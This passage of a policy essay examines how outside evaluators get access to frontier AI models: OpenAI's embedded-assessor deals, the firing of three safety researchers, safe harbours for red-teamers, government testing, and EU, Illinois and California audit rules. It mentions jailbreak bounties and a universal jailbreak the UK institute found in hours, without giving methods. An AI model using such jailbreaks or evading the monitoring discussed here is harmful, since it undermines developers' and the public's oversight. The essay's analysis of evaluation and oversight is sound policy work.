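One objection is that the questions are too narrow. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was "less expansive" than the broad survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed. An employee who found something strange in one training run could usually look at the next one, but METR's first assessment covers only one run. However, a narrow question is more likely to get a firm answer, and four organisations with separate questions can cover more than one organisation with a vague brief.

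The assessors also can't read the company's internal messages. Von Arx noted that none of them has access to OpenAI's Slack, and that only two seem able to talk to employees at all. Messages would show what staff worried about before anyone wrote a formal report. They also contain personal remarks and commercial secrets, so there is a case for limiting access, for example to channels about safety and training. But if assessors can't read any messages, their access is much harder to describe as employee-like.

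Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reported that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of an assessor's team and the employees they can interview. Some vetting is normal for people who will handle trade secrets, including employees, but employers don't usually limit which colleagues new staff can speak to.

The most important omission, which thezvi points out, is that none of the four agreements provides for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For example, if OpenAI promised to run a certain test before using a new model internally, an evaluator would have to compare the date of the test with the date staff began using the model. None of the four initial assessments includes such a check. Transluce's intended follow-on comes closest, because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions,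 but OpenAI and Transluce have agreed only that they intend to do it.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time and share what it learns. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to the tools and models that mattered most for judging important safety claims.

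The reply is partly right. The industry has no agreed standard, and companies often begin a new kind of access with a pilot. But a month earlier METR had published what it thought evaluators needed, and Anthropic had by then given six outsiders broader access on better publication terms. OpenAI could also have applied the standard in Altman's pledge. The agreements give outsiders more time and more records than OpenAI has given them before, but not employee-like access.

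By 23 November, METR's list of publications included no report from the new agreements. Apollo had not said when its four-month pilot would start. Even if it began on the day of the announcement, it would run until mid-March 2027.

### The three dismissed researchers

About six weeks before the announcement, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside team.

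Korbak said OpenAI told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he replied that "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his repeated warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. Wang said the message to remaining staff was that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

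OpenAI gave a different reason, saying a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also claimed that the breach went beyond what the researchers described in an open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. The company declined to discuss the details. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which people familiar with the matter said the case concerned confidential information allegedly shared with an outside AI safety organisation.

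Outsiders can't tell who is right. The researchers' accounts are consistent with one another, but each researcher has an interest in the outcome and may not know everything the investigation found. OpenAI also has an interest and has published no evidence.

Whoever is right, OpenAI employees now have a reason to tell embedded evaluators as little as possible. They know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that apparently involved contact with outside evaluators, but they don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong. OpenAI could reduce this fear with a written policy that defines what approved staff may share and protects them from punishment for honest answers within those limits.

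In their letter, the three urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers and to preserve people's ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed. Balesni and Korbak had feared that the company would use the dismissals to pull back from METR, but it kept working with METR, which was among the four assessors in November.

All three nevertheless saw the November terms as a retreat. Korbak called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He said he had asked colleagues why they were negotiating at all when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer.

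### The risks of being inside

An evaluator who shares an office with a developer's staff for months will probably come to like some of them. Friendship helps when staff explain what went wrong, but it makes it harder to write that a friend's work was careless. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place permanently inside large banks, and admits the comparison is imperfect. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs points out that banks get whole teams of examiners, which rotate. Rotation limits friendships, but each new evaluator needs weeks to learn the company's systems.

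A colleague who has never met the developer's staff could check whether a draft has become too kind to the developer. METR's confidentiality rules make this difficult, because even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. The rules protect Anthropic's secrets but also exclude the people best placed to challenge the team. If Anthropic agreed, METR could let one senior person outside Anthropic's office see the evidence and check drafts against it.

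Embedded evaluators also depend on the developer's equipment. A developer can usually monitor the laptops it issues, so it may learn what the evaluators are looking for before they ask anyone about it. Developers have good security reasons to keep records of laptop activity, but the contract could bar the staff under evaluation from reading them.

Evaluators also depend on the developer because there is so much material to read. Krell, who thinks six people cannot audit a leading AI company, argues that evaluators with an employee's level of access have as much to read as an employee does. They will therefore use AI to search the records, and for secret documents they may well have to use the developer's own model, with the same risk of poor analysis as in the Hugging Face investigation.

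Evaluators can measure this problem by planting known examples of misbehaviour in the records and counting how many the model finds. If it finds 18 out of 20, its success rate on similar cases is probably between about 70% and 97%. The result is weak evidence of how well the model finds kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

Working for rival developers is the hardest problem for small organisations. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so neither developer seems to have barred the whole organisation from simultaneous work, a restriction they discussed in October. A ban on individuals would still hurt small organisations. Unless Apollo has grown a lot since the start of 2026, its team of six at OpenAI is around a third of its staff. If those six could not work on another developer's models until the spring, Apollo might have to turn down a second embedded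 project, which would make it depend more on OpenAI.

Such a ban would also make it harder to compare developers. An evaluator who has seen the monitoring at only one company may assume it is normal, and so miss that it lacks a safeguard another company uses routinely. A ban on passing details between developers would protect most of the same secrets and leave evaluators free to use what they have learned.

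## Access that does not depend on the developer's consent

METR and Apollo can work inside OpenAI only because OpenAI agreed to it. Other routes give developers less say, but none gives outsiders everything they might want. The table shows what a developer can still refuse under each route.

| Route | What the developer can still refuse |
|---|---|
| Downloadable models | To publish its next model, but not the use of copies people already have |
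| Public interfaces | An account, at almost any time |
| Protected independent research | Early or deeper access, but not ordinary use in good faith |
| Voluntary government agreements | Any test, at some political cost |
| Required audits | A particular auditor, but not the audit |
| A regulator's own inspection | Very little, without risking a fine |

### Models anyone can download

A developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back. Evaluators can look inside the model, remove its refusals and repeat a test years later on an identical copy.

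Evaluators do need suitable hardware. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026 in two versions, with 1.6 trillion and 284 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the larger version fills 1,600 gigabytes of memory, so an evaluator would need 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each just to load it. Loading the smaller version would take four.

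DeepSeek said V4 was three to six months behind the leading models. An evaluator who studied only downloadable models would therefore often find a new danger after other companies' customers already had access to a model that posed it. Evaluators also can't learn much from the weights about how a developer trained its model. DeepSeek gave so few details about V4's training that one analyst suspected it had used banned Nvidia chips, and outsiders can't settle that by examining the model.

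### Bans and silent changes on public interfaces

Most leading models are available only through their developers' interfaces. The terms of use commonly forbid trying to get around the safeguards, which a safety researcher may need to do.

Developers also look for suspicious users. OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.5 include monitoring requests and banning accounts that make too many suspicious ones. A researcher who checks whether the model will help with a cyberattack sends much the same requests as an attacker, so the system may ban both. Researchers who fear losing their accounts may also leave out the most dangerous prompts, and their results will then make the model look safer than it is.

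OpenAI's Trusted Access programme lets users whom OpenAI has vetted and approved send some sensitive requests. In April 2026 Anthropic began requiring some users to prove their identity, to stop unwanted use in countries such as China and Russia. Identity checks have a good security purpose, but they make it harder to test a product anonymously, as an ordinary customer would use it.

A developer can also change the model, its instructions or its safeguards without changing the product's name. In April 2026, Anthropic admitted that its programming tool, Claude Code, had recently become worse, and blamed bugs that it had since fixed. Anyone who tested the tool in those weeks may have recorded worse results because of the bugs.

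Evaluators can protect themselves by choosing a dated version of the model where the developer offers one, and by asking the same control questions at the start and end of a study. Suppose a model answers 80% of 200 control questions correctly in the first week and 68% in the last. Treating the two runs as separate samples, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 200 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 200) ≈ 0.043

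The 12-point drop is almost three times its standard error, so something has probably changed, and the evaluator should not combine the two weeks' results. The evaluator can't tell from the control questions what changed, and they won't reveal changes that affect only other kinds of question.

### Safe harbours

Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk legal threats as well as bans. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue researchers (a legal safe harbour) or suspend their accounts (a technical safe harbour) if they act in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find.

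Researchers need both promises, because without the technical one they could lose access in the middle of a study, and without the legal one they could be sued. If the developer decides who is acting in good faith, it can favour friendly researchers, so the proposal suggested letting trusted outside bodies approve researchers, or giving suspended researchers an independent appeal.

A developer gives up little by offering a safe harbour, but researchers still see only what an ordinary customer can see. The safe harbour also binds only the company that offers it, so others could still take legal action against researchers who break a law or harm someone, for example by publishing private data that a model revealed.

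In 2025 Longpre and a larger group proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover more than ordinary software bugs, and a central body to pass each report to everyone affected. The central body matters because the same trick often works on several companies' models, so a researcher who reports it to one developer may leave the others exposed. A product built on the model may also need a separate fix.

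Developers have adopted narrower schemes. In April 2026, for example, OpenAI launched a bounty for universal jailbreaks (ones that work across many requests) against its biology safeguards. Bounties pay people to find flaws the company already worries about, so they don't help someone who wants to study a subject the company left out, such as bias or bad medical advice.

The European Union's code of practice for AI developers, published in July 2025, includes a broader promise. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give some outside evaluators free access to released models and not to retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing or publishing. The evaluators must follow certain rules, such as not disrupting the service or misusing personal data. A developer's disclosure procedure can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases where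 publication would materially increase a serious risk. The promise protects evaluators whom the developer has selected for access under the code. Someone who simply opens an account seems to have no such protection.

### Testing agreements with governments

The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI, its US counterpart, test models under voluntary agreements. When the US institute signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, it said it would receive major new models before and after their release. The UK institute has sometimes had deeper access. OpenAI said that what it supplied for the institute's work on its biological safeguards in 2025 included helpful-only models and early versions of the safeguards.

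Unlike private evaluators, government testers can use secret information about criminals and hostile states when they design their tests, but they still face short deadlines. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the AI Security Institute wrote under its earlier name, describes three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. If they reveal something worrying, staff spend another week or two on tests designed for that model. The deepest studies take several weeks and can include experiments with human volunteers, so a developer that gives testers two weeks before a release will rarely get one in time.

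The institute's test of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows how much such an agreement can achieve. Its experts found a universal jailbreak in six hours, and the finding became public even though it was embarrassing for OpenAI. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not verify this because it could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer pointed out that OpenAI also had no duty to act on the institute's findings. This is the agreement's main weakness, since the institute could publish an embarrassing result but could not insist on a second test or delay the release until it had finished testing.

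The US arrangements changed several times in 2026. In early May, news emerged that the government was considering an executive order to set up a group of officials and industry executives, who would work out how to vet models before release. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) reports that CAISI announced a day later that it had expanded its testing agreements to Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Hatheway argued that CAISI was not independent of the industry, partly because it calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government. She also objected that CAISI concentrates on national security and largely ignores other public concerns, such as privacy.

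In August the Trump administration briefed a few companies on a new framework for voluntary government reviews and told them it would not publish the framework. Semafor reported that people in the industry feared other companies would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Secrecy may protect details of the tests, but it also prevents the public from learning what the government receives, how long it has for the review and what it can publish. If a company says it completed a government review, the public can't tell whether it passed difficult tests or only attended a meeting.

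On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House accord. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and does not specify how to conduct the reviews. A company could therefore meet its commitment by having an auditor do a narrow review of documents without access to a model.

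### What the EU code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them for serious risks, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. The voluntary code of practice adds that requirement. Signing the code gives a developer a recognised way to show compliance with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta refused.

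A developer that has signed must have independent outside evaluators test a model, in addition to its own staff. It must give them adequate access, information, time and other resources. If a test requires it, this can include the model's activations and gradients, a version with few safeguards, the system prompt, training data and earlier test results. The developer may not store or analyse the prompts and answers from the tests without the evaluators' permission.

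Evaluators qualify if they know the risk in question, have experience testing models, have proper information security, and agree to protect any confidential information they need. The developer chooses among the evaluators who qualify.

The code makes two exceptions. A developer doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is "similarly safe" to one already assessed, meaning closely comparable and no riskier, or if it searched early and could not appoint anyone qualified. The code's example of such a search is a public call lasting 20 business days. It separately considers 20 business days appropriate for most tests, so a developer that needs both periods should start about eight weeks before it wants the results.

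The second exception is necessary while there are so few evaluators, but a developer could use it without searching seriously, by offering a low fee or a difficult contract and then reporting that nobody suitable had accepted. The code limits this by requiring the developer to explain to the EU's AI Office why it has no outside evaluators, and to account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

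The AI Office also receives any available reports by outside evaluators, along with the developer's own report on the model. The public may see only a summary.

### The Commission's own inspections

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these don't show whether the developer has complied, or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk across the EU, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.

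The developer must then provide access through an interface or other technical means, which can include the source code. If it refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market.

This arrangement gives the developer less control than any other described here. The Commission decides when to inspect, chooses the experts and receives their findings. But it must protect trade secrets, and the Act does not entitle the public to a copy of the evaluation.

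A right of access also doesn't give an inspector the skill to find problems. Adan and colleagues classify the AI Office's role in joint tests by government AI institutes as running tests that others had designed. That may be a sensible division of labour, but an inspector who relies on other people's tests will tend to find the problems those people expected.

### The required audit in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in July 2026. It requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Large developers are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, earned over $500 million in the previous year. A company that first qualifies later has 90 days to comply. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) compares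 the Act with the laws of California and New York, neither of which requires independent audits.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The law doesn't define "financial interest". Owning shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a large commercial relationship like the one between Anthropic and the owner of its evaluator Faculty would.

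The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the law. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks, but they could prevent a second auditor from rechecking the work.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the law, which requires it to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework has to describe, among other things, how the developer decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does about the risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

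None of OpenAI's four agreements of November 2026 provided for that kind of check. But the law lists the subjects a framework must cover and leaves the thresholds to the developer, so a developer that sets a very high threshold for danger can comply fully and still release a risky model. The law also refers to "materials" and never expressly mentions a right to query the model, so an auditor who wants to repeat a test may have to argue that this is reasonably necessary.

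The auditor's report must describe any important violations, the methods, the information reviewed and any conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted report, although the developer must keep it for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. An official who suspects that a redaction hides a serious problem may therefore need some other legal power to find out.

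### California regulates auditors

California passed two laws on 9 September 2026, and neither requires developers to be audited. SB 813 creates a status called "independent verification organization" for auditors that the state considers competent. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria, and no developer has to engage such an organisation.

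These organisations may charge market rates but can't accept payment that depends on the result. The agency must also consider whether they are free from "operational or management dependence" on the company they assess. It could decide that relying on a developer's free computing credits counts as such dependence, which would make it harder for a group like METR to qualify without paying for its own computing.

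Developers still have a reason to volunteer for audits. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by its model, an audit done to one of the recognised standards will be relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Kalkar and colleagues describe a similar incentive in Connecticut, where the state can approve up to five organisations for a pilot and companies that pass get some support in civil cases. Such incentives avoid the difficulties of forcing developers to be audited, but a developer that wants protection in court has a reason to choose a lenient auditor.

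AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts the audits it covers must be registered, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The auditor gives the report to the company it audited. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after an audit. The digest of the final law mentions a ban only while the auditor is taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore apply for a job with the company soon after giving it a favourable report, unless the law's general rules on independence prevent it.

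The table compares the enacted laws and the EU code.

| Rule | Who must give access | To what | Who chooses the evaluator | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Developers that signed it | Whatever model access and information are adequate for the test | The developer | The AI Office; the public may see a summary |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models sold in the EU | Documents and the model, possibly including source code | The Commission | The Commission |
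| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer | The developer in full; the state and the public with redactions |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | Set by contract | The developer | Set by contract |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | Set by contract | The audited company | The audited company |

### Proposals in Congress

The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July 2026, would go further than Illinois. Kalkar and colleagues report that it would require very large developers to undergo an assessment every six months to verify that they are reducing catastrophic risks. Assessors would need a licence through the Department of Commerce, and CAISI would develop standards for the assessments. The bill had not become law as of October 2026.

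Licensing would let the government keep out unqualified assessors, but a developer could still pick the most agreeable licensed one. The bill would make assessors more independent if the government also assigned them and received their complete reports.

A separate discussion draft from June, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also proposes assessments twice a year. It would protect assessors from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This would make it safer to publish a critical report but harder to hold an assessor responsible for careless work. The draft would also override some state AI laws. Illinois's law already lets developers follow a federal system instead if the state finds the federal requirements at least substantially equivalent to its own.

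### The case against compulsion

Security is the most serious objection. Each additional auditor could leak a model's secrets or have a laptop stolen, and the attacks on METR in 2026 show that evaluators are targets. But a law can set security conditions, as Illinois does, and can require that secret material stay on the developer's premises. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the body that approves evaluators also check their security and withdraw approval from any that mishandle secrets. These measures can't remove the risk, so the law should require deep access only where evaluators need it to answer their question.

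Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies. A $1 million audit, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimated for their moderate level of assurance, would cost a developer at the Illinois threshold about 0.2% of its annual revenue, plus staff time. Small evaluators could find the costs harder to bear. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reported an estimate that an earlier version of the register would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees from 50 registered auditors had to cover all of that, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. A large accounting firm could afford this, but many nonprofit laboratories could not, so the state may need to pay part of the cost or charge smaller auditors less.

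The shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to solve. Many existing evaluators know the developers' staff socially and share their ideas about which risks matter. A sudden legal duty could therefore bring in firms that know how to audit a company but not how to test a model. Citizen Portal reports that the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 "premature", arguing that without objective standards a register of AI auditors would encourage poor audits and create distrust. The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, compared registered AI auditors to the accountants who check companies' financial statements.

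The comparison with accountants is imperfect because they have agreed rules on what counts as revenue, while METR could not settle on a single figure for the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK institute also thought in its early account that the science was too new to certify a model as safe. Still, few people will train as evaluators if the work has no guaranteed customers. The Illinois and California laws deal with this fairly sensibly by enacting the duty or the register now but delaying its start until 2028 or 2029.

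Compulsory audits can also turn into routine paperwork. An auditor who checks the same list every year may miss a new danger, and the developer's staff may learn to produce the documents the auditor expects. Annual audits also come late when developers replace their models every few months, because customers may have used several new models for months by the time the auditor reports.

Kalkar and colleagues quote a warning that an evaluator who sees only what the developer chooses to show is "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them". They propose that, before starting, evaluators write down their question and the evidence they need to answer it. A developer that objected to a request would have to offer an alternative, and a neutral authority would decide. The EU already has a similar procedure for researchers who request data from large online platforms. Evaluators could also report that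 the evidence was insufficient, so a developer could not pass by withholding it.

Laws may also focus on the wrong risks. The Illinois law and both federal proposals concentrate on catastrophes at a few large companies. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to examine ordinary uses as well, such as software that screens job applicants. They are right that a model can pass a test for bioweapons and still treat applicants unfairly. But an employer can often let an auditor study its own hiring system, whereas only the developer can give access to an unreleased model, which is a reason to start the legal duty with developers.

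### Which dependencies remain

When the law requires evaluation, a developer can't avoid it altogether. An auditor in Illinois can write a harsh report knowing that the company will have to hire an auditor again next year, but the law doesn't guarantee that it will hire the same one. The Illinois law resembles the old system in Gujarat, which had compulsory audits and conflict-of-interest rules but lacked the random assignment and rechecks that the trial added.

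The Commission's power also prevents the developer from choosing the evaluator. But the Commission's experts depend on a public budget and on politicians' willingness to confront a large company. CAISI's changing role in 2026 shows how quickly a government's priorities can shift.

In practice, no law removes the need for cooperation from the developer, whose engineers have to set up the access, show evaluators where the relevant records are and explain them. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Michigan's unemployment agency held up state audits by failing to give auditors complete and timely data about the software it used. The agency relied on an outside company for that data. An AI auditor could have the same trouble if a developer keeps its records with a cloud company or another supplier, so the duty to provide evidence should extend to suppliers.

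Employees can sometimes supply missing information, and Illinois requires large developers to maintain an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns. But the law doesn't give the auditor a right to private interviews. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee may hesitate to volunteer information to an outsider, even one the law requires the company to admit.
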